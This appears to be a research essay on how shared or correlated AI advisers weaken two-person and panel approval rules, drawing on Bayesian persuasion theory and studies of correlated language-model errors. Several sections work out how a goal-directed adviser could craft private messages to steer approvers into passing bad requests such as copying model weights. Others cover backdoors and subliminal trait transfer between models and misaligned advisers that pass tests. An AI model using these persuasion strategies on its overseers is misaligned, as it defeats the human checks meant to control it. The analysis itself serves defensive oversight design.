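If approvers each approve 10% of bad requests on their own, an adviser that recommends only 1% of them is ten times as reliable. When approvers follow this adviser half the time, each one's failure rate falls from 10% to 5.5%. The probability that two approvers both fail also falls, from 1% to 0.55%. But the adviser makes larger panels worse, raising the joint failure probability from 0.1% to 0.18% for three approvers and from 0.001% to 0.05%, about fifty times as high, for five.

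The reason is easiest to see with full deference. The panel then fails whenever the adviser does, so the adviser has to replace the whole panel and not just one of its members. To do no harm, it must err on no more than pᵏ of bad requests, which is 1 in 1,000 for three independent approvers. With partial deference, the break-even error rate is

e = (pᵏ − [(1 − π)p]ᵏ) / ([p + π(1 − p)]ᵏ − [(1 − π)p]ᵏ)

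For approvers who fail on 10% of bad requests when they judge alone, the adviser may recommend at most this share of bad requests before it makes the panel worse:

| Approvers required | Follow it 10% of the time | Follow it 50% of the time | Always follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 15 | 1 in 40 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 23 | 1 in 190 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 59 | 1 in 5,200 | 1 in 100,000 |

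The table probably overstates how accurate a shared adviser must be, because it compares the adviser with approvers whose unaided errors are independent. Real approvers already misread the same ambiguous contracts. If their unaided susceptibility varies smoothly with ρ = 0.1, three of them fail together on 0.5% of bad requests, so an adviser they always follow does at least as well if it errs on no more than 1 in 200. If they are already subject to the shared shock, 1 in 85 is enough. A good shared adviser could therefore well be an improvement where approvers' errors are already strongly correlated.

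The model also assumes that approvers follow good and bad advice equally often. Approvers who can tell when the adviser is unreliable can safely use a weaker one.

An adviser's advertised accuracy probably makes it look better than it is, because that figure covers all requests, while the error rate in the table covers only bad ones. If one request in 1,000 is bad, a system that recommends approving everything is right 99.9% of the time. An organization would need to know how often the system recommends approving bad requests, and it may have seen very few of them. The calculation also treats e as a stable average. If someone can find or cause the adviser's errors, the figures for a hostile adviser apply instead.

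Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan found a similar conflict between individual and collective accuracy in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In their model, two firms take turns hiring from the same pool of applicants. Each can rank the applicants with its own evaluator or with a shared algorithm. The firms may hire better people in total when neither uses the algorithm, even if it is more accurate than either evaluator. Yet each firm can do better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it.

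Their result doesn't depend on an attack or an unusual breakdown, and neither does the example of the adviser that errs on 1% of bad requests. The firms compete for applicants, whereas only one approver needs to notice a problem, but the incentives are alike. An approver who consults the AI will make fewer mistakes and have a better personal record, and so has no reason to stop. The harm appears only in the requests that everyone approves, which can't be identified from any single approver's record.

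## When the adviser chooses what each approver hears

An adviser with a goal can partly choose how correlated the approvers' errors are, whereas the formulas for a shared adviser treated that correlation as fixed. If a request needs every approver's consent, the adviser's best strategy is to mislead them all about the same request. If one consent is enough, it can do better by misleading different approvers about different requests.

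Economists study choices like these in the theory of Bayesian persuasion. A sender commits in advance to a method of revealing evidence, and receivers who know the method draw correct conclusions from what they see. The theory does not involve AI and idealizes everyone involved, but it shows how much a persuader can achieve without lying or exploiting mistakes in reasoning.

### A prosecutor and a judge

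*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard example. A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to be right and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to run, and must report the result in full.

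Without an investigation, the judge acquits everybody. If the investigation always reveals the truth, the judge convicts 30%. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. The judge works out that each of these 60 has a 50% chance of being guilty, and convicts them all.

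The judge has heard nothing false and has reasoned correctly. Correct reasoning requires only that the judge's beliefs average out to the original 30%, and they do, because the judge thinks guilt is 50% likely in 60 cases and impossible in the other 40. The judge decides 70 of the 100 cases correctly, the same number as if the judge had acquitted everybody.

An approver who refuses unless convinced faces the same kind of decision as the judge. Let ℓ be the harm from approving a bad request divided by the benefit from approving a sound one. The approver approves a request if it is sound with probability at least ℓ/(1 + ℓ). If 30% of requests are sound, the sender can get at most 3/(7ℓ) of the bad requests approved. That is 43% for an approver like the judge, whose ℓ is 1, and 4.8% for one who must be 90% sure, whose ℓ is 9.

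A sender gains nothing from persuasion if the receiver would take the desired action anyway. An approver who expects nearly all requests to be sound may consent by default. An adviser that wanted approval would then do best to add no information. The theory therefore matters most for actions that approvers refuse unless they have a good reason to approve, as they should when asked to copy a model's weights.

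### Choosing where the errors overlap

Now suppose there are three approvers like the judge, and each considers only whether their own message is convincing. The sender can get each of them to approve 43% of bad requests, and can also choose how far those approvals coincide. The table gives the share of bad requests that pass:

| Rule | Everyone gets the same message | Messages vary independently | Sender arranges the overlap |
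|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 43% | 8% | 43% |
| 2-of-3 | 43% | 39% | 64% |
| 1-of-3 | 43% | 81% | 100% |

Every approver has the same failure rate throughout the table. The sender does best under the 3-of-3 rule when all the errors fall on the same requests, but under the 2-of-3 rule it misleads only two approvers at a time, because a third wrongful approval isn't needed. The sender would rearrange the errors if the rule changed, so an organization that measured correlation under one rule and used the result to choose another could be badly wrong.

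Arieli and Babichenko (2019), in *Private Bayesian persuasion*, study this kind of problem in general. Their sender gives each receiver a private message, and each receiver cares only about the facts and their own decision. They find the sender's best policy when each additional supporter is worth at least as much as the one before, as when everyone must approve, and when each is worth no more than the one before, as when one approval is enough. Arieli's 2017 talk on the same work adds supermajority goals and a condition that determines when a single public message is the best the sender can do. In the table, a public message is as good as private ones only when all three must consent.

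### When everyone must consent

So far a request has been either good or bad for everybody. *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent* (Bardhi and Guo, 2018) allows it to be good for one approver and bad for another. A head of security may care only about a contractor's servers, for example, and a lawyer only about the contract. Each approver gains 1 from an approved request if it satisfies their own concern and loses ℓ if it does not, and ℓ differs between approvers. None would approve without evidence. The sender wants approval regardless, and commits to a policy for revealing evidence before learning the facts. The approvers know the policy and know that their consent matters only if everyone else consents too.

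Bardhi and Guo compare general persuasion, in which the evidence each approver sees may depend on every approver's situation, with individual persuasion, in which it may depend only on that approver's situation. Under individual persuasion, the lawyer's evidence depends only on the contract.

Suppose the servers and the contract are each satisfactory half the time, independently, and each approver must be two-thirds sure that their own concern is satisfied before approving. Under individual persuasion, the sender recommends approval to each approver whenever their concern is satisfied, and half the time when it isn't. Each then approves 75% of requests, and both approve 56%. Under general persuasion, the sender can recommend approval to both approvers unless both the servers and the contract are unsatisfactory, so 75% of requests pass.

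Each approver is exactly two-thirds sure in both cases and has no reason to prefer either. But the company presumably wants both the servers and the contract to be satisfactory. Of the requests where at least one is unsatisfactory, 42% are approved under individual persuasion and 67% under general persuasion. This is another reason to divide the evidence between approvers. Giving each of them a separate session with the adviser isn't enough, because Bardhi and Guo prove that under a unanimity rule the sender loses nothing by having to generate each approver's message separately, as long as each message can still depend on all the facts.

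### Only the strictest approver counts

Approvers' interests are correlated if a request that is good for one tends to be good for the others. This concerns the facts about the request, whereas ρ measured how far the approvers' errors go together. Bardhi and Guo show that if interests are sufficiently correlated, a sender limited to individual persuasion does as well as if only the most demanding approver, the one with the highest ℓ, had to consent. General persuasion gives the sender no advantage over individual persuasion in this case.

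Suppose three approvers must be 50%, 67% and 90% sure that a request is sound before approving it, and that 30% of requests are sound for all three while the rest are bad for all three. The panel approves 4.8% of bad requests, the same share as the strictest member would approve alone. The adviser only has to persuade that member, because evidence that satisfies the strictest approver also satisfies the other two. If the three had independent interests, the adviser would have to persuade each separately, and only 9% of all requests would pass, compared with 33% when their interests coincide.

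The other two approvers may still be useful, because an organization may not know in advance who will be strictest about a given request, and a larger panel is more likely to include someone strict. But replacing the strictest member with someone more lenient can reduce protection more than adding several lenient members would increase it.

Bardhi and Guo also prove that, in either mode, requiring another approval never helps the sender, though it may make no difference. In the example, adding a fourth approver who must be 80% sure changes nothing, but adding one who must be 95% sure cuts the share of bad requests that pass from 4.8% to 2.3%.

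Each of these approvers can refuse, so on average none does worse than by refusing everything. Under general persuasion, the strictest approvers gain nothing on average, while more lenient ones may benefit from the better evidence that strict approvers require. The strictest approvers never do worse under individual persuasion than under general persuasion, and sometimes do better. Lenient approvers may prefer either mode. The sender never does better under individual persuasion.

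The strictest approver sometimes does better because the sender may tell that person the whole truth about their concern. In one of Bardhi and Guo's examples, three approvers must each be about 98% sure to approve. The sender always tells the strictest one the truth. It recommends approval to the other two in 61% and 64% of the cases where their own concerns are not satisfied, and they follow the recommendation because they trust the strictest approver to veto most bad projects. A company that tested such an adviser only on what it told the strictest approver would find nothing wrong.

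### When some approvers can be outvoted

If a rule needs fewer than all the approvers, a sender who uses general persuasion can get almost every request through. Suppose that either the head of security or the lawyer can approve a request alone. The sender almost always recommends approval to both. In rare cases, mostly when the servers and the contract are both satisfactory, the sender recommends approval to only one. Each approver reasons that their vote matters only if the other has been told to refuse, and that the request is then probably sound, so they follow a recommendation to approve. If these one-sided recommendations have a probability of 1% where they are most common and 0.01% elsewhere, 99.7% of requests pass, although only 25% satisfy both concerns.

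Real approvers probably don't reason like this. If the lawyer asked whether the contract was satisfactory, they would notice that the adviser recommends nearly everything, which makes its recommendation almost worthless. Still, Bardhi and Guo see the result as an argument for requiring unanimity when a sender communicates privately and has comprehensive evidence. Under individual persuasion, the sender can never be certain of approval, and every approver is better off than under general persuasion.

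A sender can exploit a majority rule even without private messages. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) studies a politician who can influence voters only through public evidence. Alonso and Câmara find that the evidence that is best for the politician appeals to different winning coalitions depending on what it shows, and that under simple majority rule it can leave a majority of voters worse off.

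In a simple example, three departments vote by majority on a project that would give two of them a benefit of 1 each and the third a loss of 3. Each is equally likely to be the loser, so without further information all three vote no. If the adviser truthfully announces which department will lose, the other two vote yes and the project always passes. Each department then loses a third of a unit on average. A single decision-maker could avoid this by ignoring the evidence, but no department can stop the other two from acting on it. Under unanimity, the loser would veto the project. Alonso and Câmara describe conditions under which most voters prefer a supermajority or unanimity rule.

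### When checking takes effort

Bardhi and Guo's approvers absorb evidence without effort, whereas Caillaud and Tirole (2007), in *Consensus building*, assume that committee members must make an effort to study a sponsor's report. A member who doesn't study it can refuse the project or "rubberstamp" it. When members have similar interests, one member's informed consent can persuade another to consent without reading the report, which Caillaud and Tirole call a persuasion cascade. If approval must be unanimous, a sponsor does at least as well when members' interests are more alike.

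In this setting, a second veto can even help the sponsor. Suppose half of all potential members would study the report, and each of these has a 40% chance of finding that the project benefits them. The other half are too pessimistic to read it but would follow a colleague who had read it and consented. A randomly chosen member sitting alone would approve 20% of projects, and a randomly chosen pair would approve 30%. This is consistent with Bardhi and Guo, whose approvers never refuse merely to save effort. The extra approvals aren't necessarily mistakes, since at least one member has studied each of those projects.

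The sponsor may benefit from keeping members unsure whether a colleague has studied the report. Suppose each of two members has a 40% chance of benefiting, which rises to 80% if the other benefits, and possible gains and losses are equal. If one member always studies the report, 40% of projects pass. The sponsor can raise this to 62.5% by sometimes letting neither study it, as long as neither knows whether the other has, but then nobody has read the report in three out of five approvals.

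### How well the assumptions fit an AI adviser

The first doubtful assumption is that the adviser commits in advance to a policy for what it tells each approver. An AI system's behaviour partly resembles such a commitment, because a developer fixes the model before people use it and others can test it. But approvers rarely know its policy, and a system with its own aim might behave differently during tests. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender gains at least as much with commitment as in any other form of communication, so if approvers reason correctly, an adviser gains nothing from being unable to commit.

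They may not gain much either. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers a sender who can sometimes replace an official report with a message of their choice, without the receiver knowing when. If the judge knew how often the prosecutor could do this, the prosecutor could still win 60 convictions at rates up to about 43% by making the official investigation more accurate. At higher rates, the judge would distrust every report and acquit everybody.

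Secrecy can also hurt the sender. In *Bayesian Persuasion With Private Experimentation*, senders who run tests in private and reveal only the results they like persuade less often than senders who experiment publicly, and the receiver gets better information. A sender may know something relevant before choosing the evidence, as an AI system that has read the whole file would. Hedlund (2017), in *Bayesian persuasion by a privately informed sender*, finds that either the sender's choice of evidence then reveals what the sender knows, or the evidence itself reveals the full truth. In both studies, receivers protect themselves by being suspicious of what the sender chooses to show.

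Real approvers may not be suspicious enough. If the judge believed every report of guilt, the prosecutor could report guilt every time and win 100 convictions instead of 60. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms people in practice, limited rationality may be the reason. Approvers who don't update rationally are therefore usually worse off, and the limits in the theorems no longer protect them.

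Bardhi and Guo's approvers accept weaker evidence because each counts on the others' judgement. Three approvers like the judge, with identical interests, would pass 43% of bad requests even if the sender had to generate their messages separately. If they departed from the theory and each insisted on being convinced by their own message alone, separate messages would get only 8% of bad requests through. A sender who could coordinate the messages would still get 43% through.

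The sender also needs to know how sceptical the approvers are. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who, unlike the judge, doesn't know how common guilt is. Suppose the prosecutor in the original example assumes that 30% of defendants are guilty, but the judge knows the true figure is 25%. A report of guilt then means only a 44% chance of guilt, so the judge acquits everybody. Approvers who confide in an AI system may help it avoid this mistake.

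A private check of the facts also helps, though less if the sender expects it. Suppose the check catches 20% of bad requests and never rejects a sound one. If the sender doesn't know about it, 20% fewer bad requests pass. If the sender does know, it can recommend more bad requests, because the approver will be reassured when a request passes the check, and 43% of bad requests still pass. The sender can offset any check of this kind that catches less than 57% of bad requests.

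Whether approvers benefit from comparing messages depends on the voting rule. Bardhi and Guo show that when approval must be unanimous, the sender's best policy works equally well if the messages are public or the approvers vote one after another. In the 2-of-3 example, the sender recommends a sound request to all three approvers and a bad one to only two, so approvers who compared messages would recognize every bad request. The sender would then need a policy that still worked when approvers compared messages, and the share of bad requests that passed would fall from 64% to 43%. Caillaud and Tirole's sponsor also benefits from committee members' uncertainty about whether anyone has read the report, which they could end by asking each other.

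Approvers may also act together. *Bayesian Persuasion with Externalities* (Shaki, Gan and Kraus, 2025) considers a model in which a group can jointly reject the sender's recommendations if all its members expect to gain. The sender must then find a policy that no such group would want to abandon, which can only narrow the sender's choices.

A second sender helps approvers most if the two have opposing aims. In *Multi-Sender Persuasion*, Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2024) look for equilibria, in which no sender can gain by changing only their own policy. If there is one best decision for each set of facts and the senders have enough distinct messages available, there is always an equilibrium that reveals the best decision to the receiver. No sender can prevent this alone, because the others' messages already reveal it. Hossain and colleagues also describe an earlier result by Ravindran and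 Cui that full revelation is the only equilibrium when senders have enough distinct messages and directly opposed interests, where one's gain is another's loss.

Other equilibria are possible when the senders' interests are not opposed. For example, a second prosecutor who also wanted a conviction could stay silent while the first used the investigation that produces 60 convictions. Neither prosecutor would have a reason to change strategy, because no evidence could persuade a rational judge to convict more often. Two AI advisers that both want a request approved may therefore protect the approvers no better than one. An organization that adds a second adviser gains most if that adviser has a reason to argue for refusal.

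## Whether different AI models give independent advice

An organization could give each approver a different AI adviser. If the head of research, the head of security and the lawyer each consult a system from a different company, no single system can mislead them all. But the systems may still make the same mistakes, because they were trained on much of the same text or because one was trained on another's output.

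AI models can have a common lineage because they share a developer, training data, or a base model, which is a general-purpose network that developers train further for particular uses. One model can also come from another by distillation, which means developers trained it on the other model's outputs. The relation is closest when approvers use the same deployed model in separate conversations.

### The same model in separate conversations

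Three approvers who ask one model the same question may get different replies, but the replies tend to be wrong in the same direction. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested this with Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that few people know. The correlation between the errors of two answers was 0.906 when they came from the same model and 0.591 when they came from different models. Each answer had its own random error, but this was small compared with the error the model made every time. By the formula for effective votes, thirty answers from one model carry about as much information as 1.1 independent answers.

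Individual models also tend to repeat their own answers on questions that have no right answer. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gave 12 models clinical cases that depend on values, ten times each. In the typical case, 11 of the 12 models made the same recommendation every time, while a panel of physicians was split about as evenly as a 72 to 28 vote. Consulting three physicians might therefore bring three sets of priorities to a decision, while consulting one model three times would nearly always bring only one.

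### Models from unrelated developers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, using their answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and the ratings that 20 models gave to 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description. On one leaderboard, Helm, 71 models answered 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the other, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options, and the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often than inaccurate ones, even after the researchers allowed for a shared developer.

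This measure shows that models have misconceptions in common. But approvers can only approve or refuse, so how often their models are wrong together matters more to them. Models can share misconceptions and still rarely all be wrong on the same question. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models was less accurate than the best single model (84.3% against 90.5%). Yet all 15 were wrong on only 1.6% of questions. Under a rule that requires everyone's consent, one approver with a correct model could have been enough to stop the rest, provided that the approver followed its advice.

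Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of error overlap that corrects for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them by chance. If they agree on 91%, then κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. In this simple case κ equals the pairwise correlation ρ, and both models are wrong on 5.5% of questions, compared with 1% if they were independent. The full version of κ also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each option.

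Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models in five groups of similar accuracy, comparing each model only with those from other developers. Overlap rose with capability, especially among models trained to follow instructions. Harder questions explained little of the trend. The researchers had only multiple-choice answers and have not established its cause.

Joint failures can become rarer even as models' errors overlap more, because better models also make fewer mistakes. If two models each miss 10% of bad requests and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, they both miss the same 4.6% of bad requests. If their successors each miss 5% with a correlation of 0.6, that figure falls to 3.1%. The newer pair is safer, but its second model is a weaker check on the first, since it misses 62% of the bad requests that the first one misses, up from 46%.

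### Nine judges and about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured joint failure more directly. Nine models from seven developers, including versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, answered the same 1,000 problems. Each problem gave two sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had already answered each problem, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. By that standard, each model was wrong on 28% to 36% of the problems.

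The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Their majority was right on 72.0% of the problems, about the same as the best single model's 71.8%. Kohli also simulated nine independent judges who made the same kinds of errors at the same rates, and their majority was right on about 94%. The simulation accounted for differences in problem difficulty, measured by how much the human annotators disagreed, but these differences explained only 7% of the shortfall.

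All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 problems. If their errors had been independent, multiplying their error rates would predict far fewer than one such problem. When the models all gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, so an organization could not have treated their unanimous advice as near-certain.

In Kohli's data, all nine models were wrong on 51 problems and all were right on 290. These counts suggest that susceptibility to error varies smoothly between problems. If it followed a beta distribution, models with these error rates and this correlation would all be wrong on about 47 problems and all be right on about 288. A rare shared shock with the same correlation would instead make them all wrong on about 158 and all right on about 116. Even so, a tenth model of the same kind would be expected to fail on about 90% of the problems that the other nine all got wrong.

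Changing the setup made little difference. Rewording the instructions or adding randomness left the number of effective votes near 2.2, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. The number was 2.35 and 2.48 on two other sets of problems, and 1.99 when the task was to pick the better of two AI answers.

Human annotators did better, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for a panel of ten. The comparison probably favors people, because the correct answer was whatever most of them chose. This ruled out problems on which nearly all the people were wrong, but nearly all the models could still be wrong on the same problem. Kohli also drew the simulated panels from pooled answers instead of following particular people, and approvers who share an employer and the same training may be more alike than annotators picked at random. Ambiguous problems do not explain the models' result,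 since the nine models still amounted to only 2.67 votes on the 179 problems where at least 80% of people agreed.

A larger pool of models showed more sign of a shared shock. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 developers on competition mathematics. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, about two and a half times the share that a smooth statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. That estimate depends on only 17 problems, so the true excess could be much smaller or larger.

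The form of the question also affected whether models failed together. When Chen posed a set of graduate-level science questions as multiple choice, at least one model answered each question correctly, but all of them failed on 12.7% of the same questions when they had to answer in their own words. An approver who asks an AI system to find what is wrong with a sixty-page file is asking an open question, so multiple-choice results may make a panel of different models look safer than it is.

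### Models with a common developer or base

Using models from different developers helps only a little. On the larger leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same developer gave the same wrong answer about 7 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs, and two with the same base architecture did so about 8 points more often. On Helm, the increase for models from the same developer was only 2 points.

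Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied 15 models from five families, all with weights that anyone can download. Their results appear below beside the correlations that Kohli and Chen measured:

| Study and task | Correlation within a family | Correlation across families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, relations between sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 |
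| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true and false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Gorbett and colleagues also counted how often two models both accepted a false claim, which is close to two people wrongly approving the same request. They used a simple classifier, called a probe, to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairs from different families both accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With a second type of probe, different families did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4%. The gain from mixing families is small because correlation produced only about half of the joint errors. The other half would have occurred even if the models had been independent, because each was often wrong.

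Individual pairs varied far more than families did, from 0.5% to 29%. Kohli found the same thing. The three most closely correlated pairs each combined models from different developers, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Two OpenAI models had a correlation of only 0.44, so choosing Claude and Gemini would have given less independence than choosing those two. When Kohli kept only the most accurate model from each developer, the effective number of votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard problems.

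Models from different companies can also be related. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two. Distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs, could produce similarities that a buyer would never learn about. *TokenPrint* (2026), which proposes a way to trace models' origins, found that distillation had moved a student model built on Meta's Llama measurably closer to its teacher, although the two shared no weights.

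Comparing the text that models produce may work better. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models by 20 providers. They measured how well each pair of models' answers compressed together in one computer file, after allowing for the length of the answers and the characters in them. Answers that follow similar patterns compress better together. Pairs of models that differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests, but the relationship was weak (partial correlation −0.22). Adding an existing method of inferring models' family trees did not improve the prediction.

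Tieman and Markou then assembled panels of five models that differed as much as possible. Under majority vote, these panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable panels. A unanimity rule would benefit less, because the number of questions on which all five models failed fell by only about 0.4 per 100. Tieman and Markou suspect that current models have little diversity to exploit.

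### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Models built on the same base model can share traits as well as mistakes. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model through data that seem unrelated to it. In the standard experiment, as described in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any reply that contains something other than numbers, then train a student with the same base model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl.

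Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation. If teacher and student begin with the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher's output on any subject tends to move its weights toward the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also attributes the effect mainly to patterns of internal activity specific to one model. Filtering the data for mentions of owls doesn't help because the data contains none.

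The strength of the effect depends heavily on how the student model is trained. Feng and colleagues trained a student on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favored cats. The student named the cat 87% of the time when training could change its weights only in a very restricted way, and 3% when training could change them freely. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the whole phenomenon to the restricted method, a common one called LoRA. That seems to go too far, because Tang, Anand and Paulo produced the effect without LoRA in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026).

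Tang and colleagues also tested how well a trait passes between less closely related models. When the teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of training runs gave the student a stronger preference for the animal than any untreated student had. When the two had different starting weights and their training text was in a different order, 19% did. In those successful runs, the chance of naming the animal typically rose by less than 1 percentage point, compared with 35 for identical models. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found a similar limit for a skill. A student with the teacher's base model became much better at counting letters after training on the teacher's answers to ordinary instructions, while a student from another developer did not improve.

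The boundary is weaker for another method of distillation, in which the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next word. Tang and colleagues found that, with this method, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Developers increasingly use this method. It requires access to the teacher's probabilities, so it is most likely to link models from one company, or models that use a freely available teacher.

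Most of these experiments used preferences for animals, such as a fondness for bears, which are very different from a plan to get a model's weights copied. *Beyond Owls* reports that backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input, can also pass between models. A backdoor is closer to what a company should fear from an adviser, which is that it behaves well until an important request arrives.

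### From similar advice to similar approvals

Approvers don't always follow their advisers, so their errors will usually be less correlated than their advisers' errors. Suppose two approvers each follow their own AI system half the time and otherwise judge alone, and each person and each system misses 10% of bad requests. If the correlation between the two systems' errors is r, extending Karge's result for a single adviser gives a correlation of r/4 between the approvers' errors.

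With a single shared adviser, r is 1 and both approvers fail on 3.25% of bad requests. That falls to 1% with independent models, and to about 1.9% with two models as similar as the average pair in Kohli's study, which would remove about 60% of the extra risk from sharing an adviser. In general, the share removed is 1 − r. If r were 0.9, as it was for one model's repeated answers to the Fermi questions, using separate sessions of the same model would remove only a tenth of the extra risk. These estimates are rough because Kohli's correlation covers mistakes in every direction on language problems, and nobody has measured r for requests that an approver ought to refuse.

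Evidence from forecasting also suggests that similar advice need not make people's errors similar. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Some correlation is inevitable, because two forecasters who both say 50% will make the same error whatever happens, but Spiro cites much lower correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Spiro then examined 179 questions that were open on the forecasting site Metaculus both before and after the launch of ChatGPT. Human forecasts moved towards the models' estimates, but no more than expected from people learning the facts.

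That result is only weakly reassuring. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated, and Spiro had no record of who had consulted an AI system. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to the models. An approver who knows less than the AI adviser about a contractor's servers has more reason to defer.

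Different models are no help at all when they all read a file that leaves out the failed inspection.

### Mistaken, tampered-with and misaligned advisers

Nearly all the correlations above concern advisers' unintentional errors. They suggest that a second model will catch some of the first one's errors, but far fewer than it would if their errors were independent. They also suggest that a requester could test a deceptive file on one capable model and have a fair chance that it would deceive others too.

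Using different models is most useful against tampering. If an outsider alters one supplier's system, approvers who use other suppliers still get untampered advice. The outsider would have to break into several companies to corrupt the advice every approver gets, and multi-party authorization is supposed to create that kind of obstacle.

Test scores don't reliably show whether AI advisers share an aim. Two models could make similar arithmetic mistakes without sharing an aim, or make different mistakes and still favour the same request. A misaligned adviser might also answer every test question correctly, in which case measuring error correlations beforehand would not reveal the misalignment.

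Lineage is more informative about whether models are independent. Copies of one model should count as a single adviser, because they may all have the same aim. Tieman and Markou cite the 2026 attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, in which hundreds of AI agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused. Those agents could communicate, so the incident does not show that isolated copies would all have acted the same way. Subliminal learning is a specific reason to suspect that models with a common base or teacher may share traits, even if developers have screened the training data.

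None of these studies measured whether models from unrelated developers would favour the same harmful request. A second developer's model may have no reason to favour it, but the probability of that cannot be calculated from Kohli's 0.39.

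## Whether people advised by the same AI make the same mistakes

Two AI models can make the same error without causing a wrongful approval, because people still decide whether to follow the advice. To evaluate a two-person rule, we need to measure how often both people fail, meaning they approve a bad request, after consulting the same AI. If they fail with probabilities p_A and p_B, we should compare the chance that both fail with p_A p_B, which is what we would expect if their failures were independent. We should also compare it with how often both would have failed without the AI, because people's joint failures, like those of AI models, can become rarer even as their errors overlap more.

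Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether people who authorize actions make the same mistakes when the same AI advises them. Such an experiment could give many people the same good and bad requests, let some of them consult one AI system, and count how often pairs approve the same bad request. Many medical studies test people and AI together, but *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) observes that even in medicine, reporting standards don't appear to require hospitals to report how often a clinician and a model err on the same case. The nearest evidence comes from studies in which several people read the same medical images with the same software.

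Shared advice could lead approvers to make the same mistakes, but private conversations, different expertise and distrust of the system could make their mistakes differ.

### Trainees reading the same lung scans

*Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) came closest to measuring the joint failure probability. In its first experiment, 336 medical trainees at a Chinese teaching hospital classified the same 30 lung scans as benign or malignant. The AI system marked the suspicious spot on each scan and estimated the chance of cancer, and it was right on 25 of the 30. One group used the AI during a training workshop, another while classifying the scans, a third at both stages, and a fourth not at all.

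The researchers formed every possible committee of three within each group and took a majority vote. Committees of unaided trainees were right 70.5% of the time. If the trainees had been just as accurate individually but made independent errors, their committees would have been right 75.6% of the time, or 5.1 percentage points more. The gap was 2.3 points for trainees who had AI help only while classifying the scans, so their errors were closer to independent.

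He and colleagues also counted how many other members of a group went wrong on the scans that each trainee got wrong. Each group had 84 members, so dividing this count by 83 gives roughly the chance that a second trainee errs where the first did. Multiplying by the error rate then gives the chance that both err:

| When trainees had AI help | One errs | Second errs if the first has | Both err | Both err, if independent |
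|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 32% | 57% | 18% | 10% |
| Training only | 29% | 50% | 14% | 8% |
| Classifying only | 25% | 31% | 8% | 6% |
| Both | 19% | 26% | 5% | 3% |

The trainees without AI help already made many of the same mistakes as one another, probably because some scans were hard for all of them. Those who had AI help while classifying rejected its wrong advice about two times in three. Their error rate was 33% on scans the AI got wrong and 23% on scans it got right, a fairly small difference. Using the same AI seems to have removed more shared errors than it introduced.

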